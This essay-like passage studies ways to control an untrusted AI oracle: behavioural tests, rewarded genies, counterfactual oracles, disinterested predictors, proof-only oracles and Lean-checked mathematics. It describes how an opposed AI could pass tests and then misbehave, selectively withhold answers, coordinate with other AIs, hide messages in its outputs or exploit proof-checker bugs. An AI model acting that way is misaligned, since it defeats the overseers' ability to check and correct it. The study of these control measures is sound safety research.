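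In the model, an opposed AI gains R if it misbehaves in the real task, loses 1 if it behaves well there, and gets nothing if the users don't deploy it. Suppose R is 3 and the users deploy the AI only if it passes every test. With one test, the opposed AI's best policy is to behave well 37.5% of the time. With nine tests, this rises to 67.5%, and the AI passes all nine only about 3% of the time. An AI that shares the users' aims always passes. The tests therefore screen out most opposed AIs and improve the behaviour of those that get through.

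Higher stakes make the tests less reliable. If R is 1,000, the opposed AI behaves well about 90% of the time, so it passes all nine tests in about 38% of cases and then misbehaves in the real task about one time in ten. Chen and colleagues prove that, with enough tests, users who commit to their rules can screen almost perfectly, even if the AI gets imperfect hints about whether a task is real. But an AI that can always tell tests from real tasks will pass every test and then pursue its own goals in the real task.

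### Rewarding and destroying genies

Christiano's original scheme in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* tried to make refusal unattractive. Each genie would rather be free in another world, where it can't affect humans, than be destroyed, and it cares more about avoiding destruction in this way than about harming humanity. The owner creates a new genie for every question, frees it if its proof passes the filter, and destroys it otherwise. A genie can't fake a proof, so it can cheat only by staying silent when it could have answered, and it is destroyed if it does. Genies that honestly can't find a proof are destroyed too.

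For a real AI, Christiano replaced freedom and destruction with two buttons. The AI would want people to press its reward button before its punishment button, and the users would commit to pressing one or the other based on the filter's report. He thought such an AI would be much easier to build than one that shares human values.

Critics objected that the genies could coordinate by refusing. They don't need to exchange messages, because each can predict that the others are in a similar position and will reason similarly. They also don't need the same goals. If one wants paperclips and another wants spoons, they could both benefit from releasing a new AI that makes some of each.

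Christiano replied that a genie that puts its own freedom first would never sacrifice itself for the others. A later comment suggested that this may not settle the matter, because a genie could decide to cooperate before it looks for a proof, when it doesn't yet know whether it will be a winner or a loser. Suppose 80 AIs each get one question, and half of the questions have no answer. Each AI then has a 50% chance of a reward if they all do their best. If a joint plan has a 60% chance of producing an escaped AI that later rewards all 80, each AI does better by agreeing to the plan in advance, even though some will have to refuse questions they could have answered.

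Christiano anticipated part of this problem. He wrote that the AI must care most about which button people press *first*, so that a later reward from an escaped AI can't make up for an earlier punishment. This would block the plan above, but only if someone could build an AI with exactly that preference and be sure how it would reason. Such an AI might refuse to earn its reward because it suspects that it is in a simulation and that the real button works the opposite way. Christiano conceded that nobody could prove what a rational agent would do here. He added a note to the post calling this the sticking point, and later another saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

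With the hospital's archives, the genies could agree on which keys to withhold, which is the choice that the rewards were supposed to remove.

### A reward that depends on nobody reading the answer

Stuart Armstrong proposed the counterfactual oracle, a design in which the AI's answer affects its reward only if nobody reads the answer. After the AI writes its answer, a random event determines whether anyone will see it. If nobody will, a machine checks the answer and rewards the AI for being correct. If people do read it, the AI gets a fixed reward, say zero, whatever it wrote. An AI that cares only about this reward therefore has nothing to gain from how readers react.

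This has a drawback when people ask for a prediction, because the oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer. An answer about next month's share prices could be wrong as soon as investors act on it. A question about a lost key doesn't have this problem, since the same key opens the archive whether or not anyone reads the answer.

The design works less well if the AI also cares a little about the world. Suppose the gate hides the answer from everyone with probability e and then gives a reward worth W for a correct key. If people do get the key, its effects are worth v to the AI. Compared with refusing, answering is worth

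eW + (1 − e)v

so the AI refuses if v is below −eW/(1 − e). With a reward worth 100 and one answer in 100 hidden, it refuses any key whose effects cost it more than about 1. If the gate hides half of the answers, the threshold rises to 100, but the hospital loses half of its keys. It could ask for those again, but then the AI might care about how its hidden answers affect the next round.

The harder problem is making an AI that cares only about the reward. A commenter on *Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment* discussed a similar idea, an AI that looks for the simplest proof and takes no interest in the future. The commenter pointed out that it is easier to reward only short-term results in training than to get an AI that cares only about them. An AI may still want to steer readers even if its training never rewards it for doing so.

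### A predictor with no stake in the effects

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to address this during training. They call a predictor disinterested if it has no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about. Their system would estimate the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed set of data. In the hospital's case, someone could ask 128 questions, one for each bit of the key, such as "is the first bit 1?", and send the resulting key to the verifier. If the predictor couldn't work out the key, it should estimate each probability at close to 50%.

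The design has three parts. The first prepares the data by separating facts from claims. It records most texts as "this person wrote that X", with the source and date, and records only things like measurements and checked proofs as facts. The second part is the predictor, which then has to explain why people write what they write, instead of learning to talk like them and perhaps picking up their goals. The third is a guardrail, which withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

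Bengio and colleagues call the main rule in training consequence-invariance. Developers may train the predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers, but they must never reward it, or choose one version over another, because of the effects those answers have. They may use later records of what happened only as data for a new training run.

A counter that moves one step left or right at a time illustrates the idea. If the predictor announces a probability between 25% and 75% for a step to the right, that becomes the actual probability. Any announcement in that range is therefore accurate, and the predictor could choose the ones that push the counter to a place it prefers. A consequence-invariant predictor must treat left and right alike. If it announces 60% for a step to the right at −5, it has to announce 40% at +5, so it can't push the counter towards +10 from both positions. It could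 still push the counter towards zero, which is the same distance from both, so the symmetry doesn't protect against every target. The symmetry also depends on the assumption that left and right are equally likely to begin with.

Their safety theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same training error, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. As an illustration, if one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could increase the share by a factor of at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities should be small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and training does not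 reward them.

They consider the objection that a predictor trained to be accurate might try to make the world easier to predict. They reply that the data are fixed, so changing the world can't improve its score in the current training run. They also consider that a hidden goal could arise by accident, even though nobody rewarded it, and reply with the theorem, which relies on such accidents being rare. They concede that a predictor might have learned things it can't express in words, and that their design only partly solves this.

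The argument has further limits. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for preparing the data but do not give a finished method, and they acknowledge that consequence-invariance is hard to test from a system's behaviour. They also assume that nobody has manipulated the data, and they leave deliberate misuse and groups of interacting predictors to other work.

The assumption about coordinated errors is the most important one for selective fulfilment. The theorem covers harms that a single wrong prediction is unlikely to cause, but withholding one important key takes only one refusal. If a predictor claimed not to know the bits of that key and was accurate about everything else, the argument from rarity would offer much less protection. Consequence-invariant training still removes one reason to withhold the key, because it would not have rewarded the predictor for the results of its refusals.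 The guardrail also fulfils requests selectively, since it refuses answers because of their effects, but people write its criteria and can inspect them.

### The answer is still the same answer

The number 6 that the hospital obtains after all the steps in the discrete-logarithm example still opens every copy and works on every system that it would have without those steps. Similarly, the passphrase to the diplomatic cables would have opened the same files even if a fixed list, a disguise and a thousand requests with known answers had all been in place when someone asked for it.

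The same is true when an ally of the AI wrote the archive. Disguising the requests keeps the AI from knowing which one will deliver the ally's message, but the AI can answer them all, and requests with known answers encourage it to do so. Only the conditions of a bounded use address these effects.

Disguising a request can even make the effects worse, because it prevents the AI from acting on any view about how its answer will be used, including a correct one. For example, an AI with good intentions can't recognise and refuse a thief's disguised request for a stolen key.

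| Method | What users must assume about the AI's aims | What it prevents | Does it change the effects of a released answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list with one reporting time | Nothing | Steering later questions; choosing when an answer arrives | No |
| All keys or none | Nothing | Picking out individual answers from a list | No |
| Disguised requests | Nothing | Refusing according to whose request it is, for problems that allow a full disguise | No |
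| Requests with known answers | Nothing for detection; for deterrence, that it cares about being caught | Many unnoticed refusals, but not a single rare one | No |
| Reward and punishment of separate genies | It values its own reward above anything it could gain by coordinating | Withholding answers, if the assumption holds; Christiano withdrew the scheme | No |
| Counterfactual oracle | It cares only, or mostly, about the reward for unread answers | Choosing answers or refusals for their effects on readers | No |
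| Disinterested predictor | Training has left it with no aims of its own | Choosing answers or refusals for their effects, though the safety theorem doesn't cover a single harmful refusal | Only by withholding answers that the guardrail predicts will do harm |

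## How much useful work survives the restrictions

Each restriction that protects the hospital also rules out some useful work. A strict gate discards explanations, a fixed list prevents follow-up questions, and a bounded use excludes questions that the AI proposed. The hospital can accept these losses because it wants one particular file. The restrictions could rule out more of what people want if they hope a very capable AI will solve larger problems, including the danger from other AIs. These people disagree about whether an answer can be checkable, safe to use and important at the same time.

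### An oracle that only proves theorems

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines a conversation in which Alice proposes building an AI that only answers questions. Bob first objects that its safety depends on whether its builders can give it a stable goal of answering questions and doing nothing else. It is also less useful than an AI that can act. Asking it to write the code for an AI that acts would make up for that, but safely building a question-answering AI that could do this would be no easier than building the AI that acts.

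Alice then adds restrictions one at a time. She seals the computer in a chamber on the Moon, with a single radio link for its answers. Bob points out that the currents in its transistors also produce radio waves. Alice runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware, but it could still manipulate the people who read its answers. If she doesn't tell it about people, it may deduce a great deal from its own code. So Alice limits the answer to a few bits, controls when it arrives, and asks which of two policies would better get the world out of danger from AI. Bob replies that the AI could pick the policy that leads to a hostile AI later, because it might be able to coordinate with future AIs.

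Alice's last design is the Zermelo-Fraenkel oracle, named after the standard axioms of set theory, the foundation of most mathematics. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI tries to prove it. A checker outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if not, and thermite then destroys the checker. Bob agrees that this system "might actually work", but says it is now useless.

The question of which of the two policies is better could also have a one-bit answer, but no program can check it, so the AI could give either answer. With a theorem, the answer is 1 only if the AI supplies a valid proof, so the AI can only choose whether to withhold a proof.

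Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world. She says the oracle could advance mathematics further than people could in two hundred years. Bob grants that some fields would be decades ahead, but thinks his institute's own research would be ahead by only a week or a month. He says most of that research is thinking up the theorems. The researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they want without also knowing whether it is true, and when they have, it has never taken them more than about seven days to find out.

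Bob's standard is very high. The hospital's key would be useless by the same standard, even though it saves the hospital most of the £500,000 it would otherwise spend rebuilding its records.

### Letting the AI suggest the theorem

Alice finally asks whether the oracle could also suggest theorems. For example, it might describe a tiling agent, an AI design that can build successors and have good reason to trust them to keep its goals. Bob objects that this would again let the AI send people a lot of information, giving it many ways to influence how they build future AIs.

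The checker doesn't prevent this, because every design the AI suggests can come with a true theorem. The theorem might prove that the design keeps its goals when it builds a successor, without covering how it responds to blackmail. Bob also worries about "Pascal's mugging", in which someone controls a decision-maker by promising an enormous reward with only a tiny chance of being real. A design can have either weakness and still satisfy every theorem the AI chose to present.

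So the oracle is safe only while people decide what to prove, and for Bob's institute that is the hard part.

### Whether people can check a plan that matters

*AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay by Yudkowsky on MIRI's website, argues more generally that a safe but weak AI doesn't solve the problem, because someone else will later build a stronger one. Yudkowsky concludes that the first developers need a "pivotal" use of AI, powerful enough to prevent everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example of the power required is destroying all GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, though he says he doesn't advocate it.

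According to the essay, no output of an AI is both pivotal and checkable by people. If people could already carry out a pivotal plan, they wouldn't need the AI, so the plan must rely on something the AI knows and they don't. The plan also has to work in the real world, which people only partly understand, so they can't predict all its effects. They could do so only if the AI were much weaker than they are in that field. Yudkowsky compares this to showing someone from the thirteenth century a correct design for an air conditioner. They wouldn't understand why cold air comes out, because the design uses laws of physics they have never heard of.

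This argument is strong for plans but weaker for answers like the hospital's key. The staff couldn't have found the key themselves and may never learn how the AI found it, but they can check it with one decryption. Yudkowsky would reply that no such answer is pivotal. He doesn't prove this. His evidence is that people have looked for a weak but pivotal use and found none, and that he sees no reason why one should exist.

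In a published reply, Christiano called the claim about checking probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argued that in virtually every field of research and development, checking a solution is much easier than producing one. He also disliked the idea of pivotal acts. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* treats the dispute over checking as the central disagreement. Its author guesses that adopting Christiano's belief that checking is generally easy would make most of their other views on AI match his.

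But experience in research mostly comes from work by people who aren't trying to deceive their reviewers. Suppose a design has 100 places where a fault could occur, and the reviewers always overlook one of them. An honest engineer who makes one mistake in a random place gets it past them 1% of the time. A hostile designer who knows which place they overlook succeeds every time. So checking can fail against an untrusted AI even if Christiano is right about how much effort it takes. A proof checker avoids this problem because it examines every step, but it works only on questions that people can state exactly.

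### What a proof oracle could do

One response to *AGI Ruin* accepted the need for a pivotal act and discussed whether a strictly checked oracle could achieve one. It proposed extending the range of problems the oracle could handle by using interactive proofs, in which the checker asks the AI random questions.

An interactive proof can confirm that something doesn't exist. Suppose the AI claims that two networks have different shapes, meaning that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. The checker secretly picks one network, renames its points at random, and asks the AI which network the renamed copy came from. If the shapes differ, a capable AI can always tell. If they are the same, the copy could equally well have come from either, so the AI has to guess. It would guess correctly twenty times in a row only about once in a million attempts.

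Christiano's proof search was open to false "no" answers. With interactive proofs, the AI has to convince the checker of a "no" as well. In theory, the method covers every yes-or-no question that a computer could settle with a limited amount of memory, however long it took. People could then ask for the shortest proof of a theorem, with ties broken alphabetically, and confirm that no other proof comes before it, so even a theorem with a million proofs would have only one acceptable answer. The AI could still refuse to take part, which the proposal described as a potentially fatal obstacle. The proposal also left open how much extra computing the AI would need to convince the checker.

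The proposal's author rated the possible uses as follows.

| Use of the oracle | Is it possible? | Would it be pivotal? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems, designing software and hardware to a specification, finding security holes, breaking ciphers | Pretty clearly | Probably not |
| Designing nanotechnology (machines built molecule by molecule) | Unclear | Clearly |
| Finding better designs for AI components | Probably | No |
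| Finding AI designs that people can understand | Unclear | Maybe |

These are one person's rough judgements. People can already write exact requests for everything in the first row, but for nanotechnology, someone would first have to describe the device and how to make it mathematically. This may be possible because the laws of physics are mathematical, but the author didn't claim to know how hard it would be. If writing the request takes most of the work, the oracle saves people little effort.

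The keys and security holes in the first row are also among the hardest answers to use safely. The author considered choosing the questions in advance, but feared this could be a severe handicap because people would need to plan every step toward a pivotal act before asking anything.

### Software that comes with a proof

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have argued for using untrusted AI to produce machine-checked code and proofs. The AI writes a program and a proof that the program meets a specification, and people run the program only if a checker accepts the proof. They have to trust only the checker and the specification, and they don't have to understand how the AI found the program.

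Writing the specification is the difficult part. Suppose the hospital wants software for an infusion pump and requires that it never deliver more than 5 millilitres an hour. A program that delivers nothing meets this requirement. The hospital can add that the pump must deliver what the nurse has set, to within 1%. But the AI can still choose anything the specification doesn't cover, such as what happens if two nurses enter different doses at once, or whether the pump leaks patient data through the timing of its network messages.

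Critics add that writing a formal specification often takes at least as much work as writing the program, and that security experts tend to distrust the assumptions behind such proofs. The method saves the most work when the specification is short and the program is long. For example, the main requirement for file compression is that unpacking a compressed file gives back the original. But many compressed files can unpack to the same original, so a hostile program could hide messages in which one it produces.

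### Research mathematics in 2026

Mathematics suits this approach better than most software does because mathematicians already state theorems precisely. In 2026, AI systems began producing research mathematics in large quantities. Quartz (2026) reported that in August OpenAI released its model Astra's solutions to ten problems that had each been open for at least ten years. All ten came with complete proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs, which its staff had helped to put into Lean.

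In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reports that 162 of the manuscripts, or 22%, had formal proofs verified in Lean two days after the release. By late November, formal proofs covered about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The first percentage counts manuscripts and the second counts main results, so they don't show exactly how much OpenAI added in between.

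Outside mathematicians soon found mistakes, and within two days OpenAI had withdrawn three papers because of a significant error. It later corrected others whose errors invalidated their conclusions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs without a Lean version might contain serious errors. The independent advisory group OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes.

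The best-checked result came in November, and it was the one Alice had suggested. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.)

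The certificate rests on four checks. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was Mathlib's statement and not a similar-looking one. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. An extra assumption hidden in 17 million lines could make the result worthless.

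The proof checkers also had to be checked. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers that year, and some people wondered whether an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner considered the worry theoretical because he hadn't seen any AI do this unprompted. But he had just written a checker with a formal proof of its own reliability, and the community used it on the Riemann hypothesis. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the final checks also ran on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have affected them.

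Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose AI had helped write the proof. This would be a problem if the AI were assumed to be hostile, but the certificate doesn't depend on his checks alone, because many other people compiled the code and ran checkers themselves.

This supports Christiano's view, at least in mathematics. The problem had been open for 167 years, and the check took about a day. The case also counters the suspicion that people could only check easy or unimportant results this way. But it has little bearing on Bob's objection, since he had already granted that an oracle could put parts of mathematics decades ahead.

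### What one bit of the proof is worth

Alice's oracle would have discarded the 17 million lines and reported only a 1, but that single bit would still have been valuable. Many results have been proved on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and a proof of it confirms them all at once, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out. It also confirms a claim in OpenAI's October release, that the function in the hypothesis has no zeros whose real part exceeds 7/8. The hypothesis implies this, so the claim is true even if the manuscript's own argument is wrong.

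Mathematicians can build on such a result without understanding it. Vedomosti's *FT* (2026) reports that a proof released by OpenAI simplified the research of Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, who wasn't sure that anyone understood the proof.

But people can't understand a proof from one bit. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, hoped that a correct and *understood* proof would work like a Rosetta Stone between branches of mathematics. To understand the proof, people need the proof itself, which takes up about 239 million bytes, or 1.9 billion bits. The rules of logic fix some of those bits, but the AI may have been free to choose many others.

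They will also need explanations, which the Lean certificate doesn't cover. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, a machine-generated draft of the full argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge conceded that his account of Claude's part, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". A similar gap appeared in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thought the Lean code did solve the problem, but anyone who trusted the paper because of the Lean proof was relying on an argument that no computer had checked.

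### Who chose the theorems, and who can use them

The Riemann hypothesis passes one important test for a bounded use, since mathematicians were asking about it long before AI existed. The October manuscripts may fail that test. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. Infobae reports that they suggested the model had posed the problems itself, and that OpenAI didn't respond to a magazine's question about this. If they are right, the model was free to choose its own problems, which Bob refused to let Alice's oracle do. A Lean proof can't show whether the model used this freedom to cause harm, though nothing suggests that it did.

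Outsiders also can't see the pattern of the model's refusals. Sutherland wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model had failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the failures have anything in common. OpenAI decided which results were significant enough to release, so even a full list of manuscripts reflects its choices as well as the model's.

Once a result is published, anyone who reads it can decide how to use it. This seems a small risk for the Riemann hypothesis, which has no immediate practical applications. The risk is harder to judge for OpenAI's claim, also from October, to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis puts a limit on how fast any algorithm can decide whether a long list of yes-or-no conditions can all hold at once. Searching for an encryption key is a problem of this type. The disproof may make no difference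 to real ciphers, because an algorithm that is faster on extremely long lists can still be slower than trying every key on a list of ordinary length. OpenAI released the model's output so that experts could begin to work out what it meant, which means nobody could have listed its uses beforehand and checked that each was acceptable.

OpenAI handled another October result more cautiously. It said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a mathematically sound theory. Instead of publishing the 1,147-page proof, OpenAI gave it to a committee of five physicists, who said they wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. Requiring correctness is sensible for a mathematics paper, but the hospital's verifier would have applied the same condition to the passphrase for the diplomatic cables.
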